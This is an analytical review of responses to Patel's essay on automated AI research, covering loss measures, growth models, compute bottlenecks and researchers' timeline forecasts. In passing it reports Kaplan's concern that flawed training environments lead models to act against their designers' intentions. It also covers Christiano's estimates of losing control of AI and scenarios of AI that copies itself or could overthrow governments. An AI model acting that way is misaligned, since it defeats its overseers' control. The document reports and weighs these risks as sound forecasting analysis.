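Nine days after Patel's essay, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on its own code, which it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote *Perplexity and Intelligence* to propose a basis for shared safety limits, but he agrees with Patel about how much the loss matters. He thinks most of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he also thinks AI could help produce a burst of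 breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Patel predicts expert ability in every field, but we can't tell from a lower loss which fields will improve.

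In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The geometric mean of the probability that a model gives to the correct token rose by roughly 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

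If AI caused that change, the avalanche Patel predicts may have begun. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. The bend in METR's graph falls at about the time of OpenAI's Spud model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply everything its human researchers had learned in the meantime and put far more compute into its next few models. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

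OpenAI's chart can't settle the matter because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help to separate better methods from bigger runs. Differences in training data could also affect OpenAI's record. A model trained on more code will probably predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no more intelligent in general. Patel and Han decided against comparing their models by loss on a fixed text because the models had been trained on different data. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

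The long flat stretch before the bend may be a bigger problem for Patel's argument than doubts about the bend itself. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining, so a researcher who judged progress by loss alone would have missed nearly all of it.

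Loss has fallen recently, but two broad indices of model ability, including Epoch's, show no matching break in trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Kaplan's criticism

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Patel has a similar use in mind. Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit on AI development, and not all of his objections count against Patel.

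He objects first that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149, so anyone choosing between them by loss would have picked the weaker model. This weakens Patel's reply to Wu, because the measure he calls the basis of progress in pretraining is a poor guide to how able the finished model will be.

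Kaplan complains that loss is easy to game, because a company could stay under a limit by changing its training so that the reported loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A company trying to build a better model has no reason to do that. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their loss per token look lower. This hardly affects Patel's argument, because a laboratory comparing two of its own recipes can split the text the same way both times.

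Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn to act against their designers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This directly supports Wu, because even a company with a strong incentive to get its environments right appears to have used flawed ones. Patel could reply that AI will also learn to build and check environments, but a company would need a reliable way to measure an environment's quality before it could train AI to do this.

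## Would automated researchers bring an explosion?

If companies do find good measures and build AI systems that match the best human researchers, Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Economists and AI researchers were studying whether automated research would cause such a speedup well before his essay, and most of the evidence comes from their work rather than from replies to him.

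The obvious reason to expect an explosion is the number of researchers that automation could add. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an automated researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its compute for research and serve no customers.

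*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests a way to judge how much such a workforce would speed up progress. It imagines a company with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. The less progress someone expects from that company, the more they should expect from one with many more, faster automated researchers. The two effects may differ in size, though, because a company that lost most of its researchers might leave chips idle, while one that gained millions would soon run short of chips.

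### The growth model

Most forecasts of an explosion use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A is the quality of a company's software, for instance how much it can get out of a given amount of compute, and R is research effort:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps and is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

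While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time only if the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, is greater than 1.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 0.93 times as long as the last (2^−0.1). If λ is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long (2^0.15). Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months, counting only software improvements that make training more efficient. If the first doubling takes that long, the tenth would take 2.4 months with λ at 0.6 and 11.5 months with λ at 0.35.

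Neither case produces six years of software progress in one year, as Patel predicted. Six years of progress is 16 doublings at the current rate of 4.5 months each. Those doublings would take 45 months with λ at 0.6, and more than 14 years with λ at 0.35. Chan and colleagues use more favourable values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress is then ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, but the 16 doublings still take about 19 months.

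Patel's year becomes possible if research effort also jumps at the moment of automation, from thousands of people to millions of AIs. With λ at 0.6, a ninefold jump would fit the 16 doublings into a year. With λ at 0.35, the jump would have to be about 2,100-fold, which is within the range that the workforce estimate implies. So Patel could be right about the year even if r is below 1. The burst would then fade, which matters for his third claim because he expects superintelligence to come after that year.

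No one has tested the model on a jump like that. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in it, enough researchers would produce almost any amount of progress at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity can't be doubled in ten minutes by any number of engineers, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

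In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Patel's prediction doesn't require infinite growth, and Ord finds that progress can still be faster than exponential when every round takes the same time. But the length of a round limits how many fit into a year. A large training run can take three months or more, which leaves time for at most four in a row. Matching the three generations from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in four runs would require each run to deliver three quarters of a generation's improvement. Companies could ease this limit by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training faster.

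### Is the ratio above 1?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate of r with earlier ones, including one by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden and one that Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
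| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, and its data are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly, the true ratio is higher. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the true ratio lower. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining.

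Tadepalli also thinks a single measure of research effort is inadequate, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone would leave people holding up progress on the remaining tasks, while capability gains alone would spread the same chips more thinly across more tasks.

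On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability easily meets its condition for an explosion and efficiency barely does. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. When he drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. But the results do show that efficiency growth matters most. There was never an explosion in the fifth of cases where it was slowest, and there was one in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

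Patel's study with Han would imply a lower ratio. If its two gains multiply, better data and recipes made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 0.63 a year on the same scale. Dividing that by Tadepalli's figure for staff gives a ratio of 0.73. This is a rough check, because the study covered only the pretraining of tiny models, while Tadepalli's ratio depends on how fast the cost of running a finished model falls. Still, 0.63 is well within the range he considers plausible.

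### Waiting for experiments

Neither Tadepalli's model nor Chan and colleagues' calculation accounts for the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main obstacle to faster progress was the time experiments take to run.

Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, and researchers spend three of them waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would take three weeks, so AI could speed it up at most fourfold. More generally, let s be the share of research time spent on waiting that AI cannot shorten, and suppose AI does the rest k times as fast:

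speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If AI does all but a share s of the research k times as fast, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however large k gets. Making six years of progress in one year therefore requires s to be below one sixth. If k is only 10, s has to be below about 7%.

Even a sixfold speed-up is probably too little, because part of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came from growing compute. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and compute for the rest. If the same split applies to progress in general, and compute keeps growing at its usual pace during Patel's year, software would have to improve almost 12 times as fast as before. That means about 32 doublings instead of 16, and s would have to be below one twelfth. Tadepalli considers software shares from 31% to 71%, and over that range the required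 speed-up falls from 17 times to 8.

This calculation treats the waiting as fixed, but researchers can sometimes think harder and run fewer experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research output, however many researchers there are. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for the missing chips, and an explosion looks at least possible.

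A ceiling might still be high enough for Patel. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour (L) and compute (K) count equally, the formula is:

pace = (½ L^−0.2 + ½ K^−0.2)^−5

With K fixed at 1, a hundred times as much labour makes progress six times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about ten times as fast. So on these assumptions, a company that replaced thousands of people with millions of AIs would get close to the speed-up Patel's prediction requires, even though its limited supply of chips would eventually stop the explosion.

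Ho and Whitfill use a formula without a ceiling, but their numbers are less favourable to a lasting explosion. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If only labour grows, r must therefore be divided by three, which brings all their estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

### Getting more from the same chips

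Researchers could run smaller experiments. They already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve such predictions. But the benefits of some methods, such as mixture of experts, appear only at large scale, as Tillman and Davidson discussed in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode from five days after Patel's essay. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the little data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

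Choosing experiments better would also help. According to *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction?*, the slowest step limits a complex process, but excellent choices could partly make up for experiments that run no faster. Suppose the researchers in the 12-week project ran ten equally long experiments to find one idea that worked. An AI that picked the right one first would cut the waiting from three weeks to about two days and raise the maximum speed-up from 4 to 40. That is the ideal case, because researchers often learn from a failed experiment which one to try next.

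Finally, AI could write more efficient code, so that each experiment needs less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggests that AI could keep shortening both. This works well if a company keeps running experiments of the same size. But if it uses the savings to train a stronger model and has to test ideas at that larger scale, the experiments take as long as before.

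In July, two researchers who co-wrote a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). They considered shortages of data, chips and experiments, and the possibility that AI would get better only at certain kinds of research. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a reason to take Patel's second claim seriously, though they were much less confident than he is.

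### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil made a similar point to Patel in person in their conversation of 27 November with Daniel Kokotajlo. He said he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, compute is fixed and data is roughly fixed, except for what AI generates. Better AIs use those resources so much more efficiently that they produce still better AIs, and this continues through many factors of ten before it fizzles out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability.

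Erdil's doubt fits the estimates of r, including his own from chess. An explosion that lasts through many factors of ten needs r to stay above 1 throughout, and the data can't show that it is above 1 even now. But the example Erdil gave Patel, ten years of progress in six months, is more extreme than Patel's scenario. It requires 20 times the normal pace, while Patel's requires six times. A short burst that soon ran out of compute could satisfy Patel's second claim without being what Erdil had in mind.

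Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that the companies will completely automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. He thinks weaknesses such as AI needing far more data than people do would then "melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

Patel makes the same argument about today's weaknesses. But Erdil doubts the acceleration itself. Even if AI automates all AI research in 2027, as Kokotajlo expects, progress could slow down because good ideas could become too scarce or experiments too expensive.

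### Faster engineering, same kind of model

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, had accepted much of the case for automation five weeks before Patel's essay. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) explains that he had wondered why leading researchers expected AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years, and concluded that they were seeing huge gains in engineering. He agrees that in a few years AI will be superhuman at making programs run across many chips. He even finds it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the design and data selection for the current class of models.

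But Lambert doesn't think this will make models "dramatically different in nature". Engineers can measure how many tokens a chip processes per second or what an answer costs, and AI can improve such numbers step by step. He expects the gains to make AI much cheaper and experiments much easier. He also thinks that within a few years AI could get models running almost as efficiently as current chips allow. Further large savings would then depend on designing chips and models together, which takes longer. That limits how much more a company can get from its existing chips by writing better code.

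Lambert challenges Patel's prediction by accepting his strongest evidence, the measurable parts of AI research, and drawing a different conclusion from it. Lambert expects AI to spread widely through the economy, even if it never becomes superhuman in an economically valuable way outside mathematics and coding. An earlier article, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, likewise predicted that AI would become reliable at many tasks it once nearly always failed, without changing the basic nature of fields such as software.

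The weak point in Lambert's argument is that easier experiments also help researchers look for new kinds of models. Lambert himself expects good ideas to become more valuable as engineering gets easier, and sees the search for new model designs as an important use of automated research. If AI can run a hundred times as many experiments, somebody may find the missing idea sooner, even if AI is no better than people at thinking of it.

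Researchers who talked to Patel in September, two months before the essay, described what might go wrong. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive, because its weaker abilities and poor judgement slow the work. He said people repeatedly greet a new model as AGI and find it rather dumb a month later. Beren Millidge told Patel that AI might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment and still disappoint in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement.

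### "Do you have a real job?"

Jim, the commenter who asked whether Patel had a real job, made the same complaint about the real world, based on his daily work with AI.

Patel replied that he does use AI daily, but that AI is strong in only a small part of the economy. He put information technology at 1% of the economy and well-defined coding tasks at a small fraction of that, so he thought most people should not expect to see superhuman AI in their jobs. He expects AI research to be an exception, and expects automated researchers to then build models that are better at everything.

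This is a fair reply to Jim, since a weak office assistant and a strong AI researcher can exist at the same time. It also means people in ordinary jobs might see little sign of an explosion until it was well under way, so their experience is weak evidence for or against Patel's prediction.

The last step, from better AI research to better AI in general, is harder to defend. Patel compares GPT-3 with GPT-6. He regards both as narrow, but GPT-6 is far better at almost everything, which shows that AI research can produce broad gains. But the researchers also had fast-growing compute and, as Patel pointed out in 2025, practice questions from experts in many fields. Automated researchers can write and check their own coding exercises, while Chan and colleagues warn that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Davidson thinks that neither a shortage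 of data nor AI that does well only in the laboratory would stop an explosion.

Another six years' worth of progress in a single year might also fall short, because models would have to gain the ability to learn on the job, which they did not gain in the six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

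## How forecasters and researchers responded

Patel published his essay during a rush of new forecasts, few of which were replies to him. The AI Futures Project released its forecast three days before the essay. Paul Christiano, who used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave his on Patel's podcast three days after the essay, but he was explaining his own view of the next year. Jim and Cindy Wu answered the essay without giving a date or a probability. Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Patel and gave numbers, though he discussed Patel's change of mind together with several others.

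### The AI Futures Project's update

On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward the AI Futures Project's dates for two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI researcher:** roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human team in the world without any AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027.
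- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters put the chance of this before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

The project defines the superhuman AI researcher by comparing whole workforces, so this milestone differs from Patel's first claim, although the two sound similar. Millions of fast AI researchers might get more done than a few thousand brilliant people, even if no single AI had the judgement of the best person. A company could therefore reach the milestone before AI is as good as the best researchers in Patel's sense.

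The project's forecasts had changed a lot in under three months. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's report did more than anything else to change their minds. They calculate from it that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

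Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
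- Running the project's full model, and keeping only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The three simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup of research by AI, so their dates could be too late. Workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The methods agree partly because they rely heavily on evidence about one company, Anthropic. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, several of the dates are too early.

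That possibility deserves more weight than the forecasts seem to give it. When something with a modelled probability below 4% apparently happens, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by only 1.3 times. The forecasters looked for faults in their model and reached no strong conclusions. They had published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main result.

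### Mowshowitz's assessment

On 18 November Mowshowitz called the general move towards shorter timelines, including Patel's, "directionally correct", but he disagreed with the AI Futures Project about how far that move should go. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

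This is close to Patel's central estimate, also late 2028. Mowshowitz worries more about readers who now expect superintelligence in 2027. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give that no meaningful chance, but also a mistake to make plans that work only if it arrives that year. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot, and the past data are noisy.

He was impatient with people who had needed METR to persuade them. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing similar progress for months, and he asked what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. He thought many of these people should have changed their minds much earlier.

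The criticism is fair to make of anyone who had entirely ignored the companies' figures. But METR's judgement was the first detailed one from outside the companies. The criticism also applies only partly to Patel, because METR's report was not his main reason for changing his mind.

### Christiano's one in three

Christiano gave three lectures on the state of AI in November, along with the interview with Patel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel summarised this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

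Christiano gives one-in-three odds that AI will be able to overthrow the government, but short versions of his forecast can easily make it sound as though he means that it will. He separately put the risk of people losing control of AI over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks the risk is well above 10% if the companies go at full speed without precautions that would slow them significantly.

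Christiano starts from the same feedback loop as Patel but draws a more urgent conclusion. He wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until their security can prevent theft of the results. Otherwise, he fears, if a company built a dangerous system and delayed releasing it, thieves might steal the model or the method for making it.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo, Ball and Valentine

On 27 November Patel asked Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo how soon they expected "extreme superintelligence". Patel wrote in his notes that Kokotajlo gave an explosion before 2029 a probability of over 50% and Erdil gave it around 20%, though Erdil's own wording was slightly different. He gave "maybe" 10–20% to a software-only singularity over the next three years, which runs almost to the end of 2029. Kokotajlo said that if AI doesn't fully automate AI research in 2027, it might do so in 2028 or 2029.

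Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion so soon is compatible with his median of 2040 for full automation if he expects a short period of high risk followed by much slower progress. If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, the first 20 percentage points of probability fall in about two years, and the next 30 are spread over about a dozen, at two or three points a year. He still takes AI progress in the meantime seriously, and for 2027 he predicts AI that can control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

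Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, published two essays on the subject in February, nine months before Patel, called *On Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a passage that appears in *Monday AI Radar 12*, he wrote that the leading American companies had already begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. He expected the pace to increase during 2026, and each company's effective workforce, counting AI, to grow beyond its few thousand people within a year or two. This forecast concerns the number of researchers, and the shortage of chips for experiments could still limit what they achieve. In November Ball wrote about what to call recursive self-improvement and how to approach it, and Mowshowitz discusses that post alongside Patel's essay.

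At the end of the month, Valentine (2026) published *Cold Takes*, a list of opinions he expected most readers of the forum LessWrong to share. He gave about a 20% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027, and thinks it will probably arrive within three years.

### Comparing the forecasts

An asterisk marks a forecast that assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development. All dates are in 2026.

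| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Answering Patel's essay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, 13 November | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | His own forecast |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | His own forecast |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI researchers alone preferable to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027* | No, published earlier |
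| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028* | No, published earlier |
| Christiano, 16 November | AI that could overthrow the government | About one in three within a year* | No, though on Patel's podcast |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | AI that can take over AI research | Below 50% in 2027 | Yes, among other forecasts |
| Tadepalli, 22 November | Superintelligence | Not likely in 2027 | No, answering the AI Futures Project |
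| Kokotajlo, 27 November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly above 50% in 2027 | Answering Patel's questions |
| Kokotajlo, 27 November | Explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | Answering Patel's questions |
| Erdil, 27 November | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Answering Patel's questions |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 | Answering Patel's questions |
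| Valentine, 29 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | About 20% by the end of 2027 | No |
| Ball, February | Companies' effective workforces grow from a few thousand | Within a year or two | No, published earlier |

Ranking these people from most to least bullish by their numbers would be a mistake. Erdil and Valentine both give about 20%, but Valentine's forecast covers one year less, so he may well expect AI to improve faster. Patel gives no probabilities, so his "by 2030" could mean he thinks superintelligence by then is slightly more likely than not, or nearly certain.

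The predicted events differ even more than their dates. An AI might do research as well as anyone at OpenAI and still fail at editing Patel's videos. An AI that could do every office job better than any expert might be unable to overthrow a government if its owners ran only a few copies in a well-guarded data centre. Conversely, a system that was superb at breaking into computers and copying itself might be a serious threat to a government while being worse at tax law than the best lawyers. And if Erdil's "full automation" includes physical work, it also needs robots that can do a nurse's or a plumber's job, which none of the forecasts about researchers require.

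Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by a timeline. They include the time until AI has a particular ability, until it changes the physical world, until people can no longer affect what happens and, last on his list, until everyone is dead. Someone who expects AI to have a particular ability in 2027 might reasonably expect it to change the physical world only years later.

The condition about slowing down matters too, because several of these forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by a certain date if nobody slows development, and a 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it. Their overall probability is then 40%, so quoting the 50% without the condition would make them sound more certain than they are.

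### The sceptics

The sceptics mostly disputed claims by the AI Futures Project and METR, and the 2027 date. Tadepalli gave the most detailed critique. He had earlier written an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but changed his mind after more thought and new evidence. Besides his points about experiment compute and the step from AI research to other fields, he doubts reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them up to 12 times as fast.

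Tadepalli tests a more modest figure of seven, using the formula he borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt. If labour becomes seven times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Cutting experiment compute to 9% of its present level would slow progress by about the same factor, since 0.09^0.45 is 0.34. So if the figure of seven were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or firing 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects the researchers themselves would reject both claims.

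OpenAI asked its staff a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This understates the total help from AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and it describes a different company. But people probably find it easier to say what they would give up for a tool than to estimate how many times faster it makes them, so the OpenAI answers are a good reason to distrust the figure of 12.

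Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many people, including him, had stopped counting among the leading companies. Its newest models do very well on benchmarks. He asks how DeepMind could have caught up if better internal AI gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage in research. He concedes that DeepMind is probably still behind on unreleased models. It might also have caught up for some other reason, such as better use of its chips, so this is weaker evidence than the survey.

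In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had argued that an explosion was not imminent in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on Noah Smith's blog. A week after Patel's essay, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) examined the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. It compared forecasts based on benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google had reported about real work inside their companies. By Naam's comparison, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmarks imply lengths 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are too high by a factor of more than 100.

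A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If task length doubled every four months, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by only 20 months, and Patel's prediction for 2030 could easily still be right. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is more damaging to the prediction. Task lengths inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But these data cover only four months, and the mix of tasks that staff gave to AI may have changed as they learned what it could do.

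Neither sceptic gives much reason to reject Patel's central dates, since someone can think 2027 is far too early and still expect AI to match the best researchers by the end of 2028. Tadepalli's doubt about whether AI research will lead to expertise in every other field is a bigger problem for Patel, because it could delay superintelligence even if the research goes as he expects.

Smith has come to doubt that AI safety discussions should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near. Williams thinks believers in imminent superintelligence are right about the direction of AI, but treats how fast and how far it will go as a separate matter. He doesn't think anyone can dismiss these believers as charlatans, since they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records.

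### How independent are the responses?

Many of the well-informed people who shortened their timelines in the same month were reacting to METR's report, so their changes of view are not all separate evidence. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) wrote in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the report had "spooked a lot of rationalists and AI insiders".

Suppose five people each think there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by some date, then read the same report and move to 40%. Their odds have risen from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. A sixth person who also starts at 20% and treats the five updates as separate pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 2.7 five times and end up at 97%. If the report deserves the weight the others gave it, the sixth person should also end up at 40%.

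The forecasters also talk to one another. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project commented on Cotra's article about METR's report before she published it. In it, she calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was already shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano on Patel's podcast, which led him to shorten them further. Valentine's own estimate is 20%, but he mentions Christiano's figure when he says that people who have read more than he has could plausibly go higher.

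Patel's essay is also directly connected to the AI Futures Project. One of the three people he thanks for "pairing" with him through significant parts of the writing and research is Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. The essay therefore isn't independent confirmation of the project's views. But Patel didn't simply adopt those views, since his central date for AI that matches the best researchers is about a year later than the project's date for its own version of that milestone.

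Forecasters can improve their forecasts by talking to each other, because they find mistakes in one another's arguments. They don't always end up agreeing. Erdil had discussed the same ideas with the same people and still put the chance of an explosion at 10–20%. But these conversations make it harder to tell how many people reached a conclusion independently.

People who publish their views are not a random sample. Valentine complains that LessWrong's users stay quiet when they have nothing to disagree with, so the forum looks more divided than its members are. If he is right, counting posts for and against short timelines would underestimate how many users expect superintelligence soon. Even an accurate count would cover only one community, and many of its members read the same writers.

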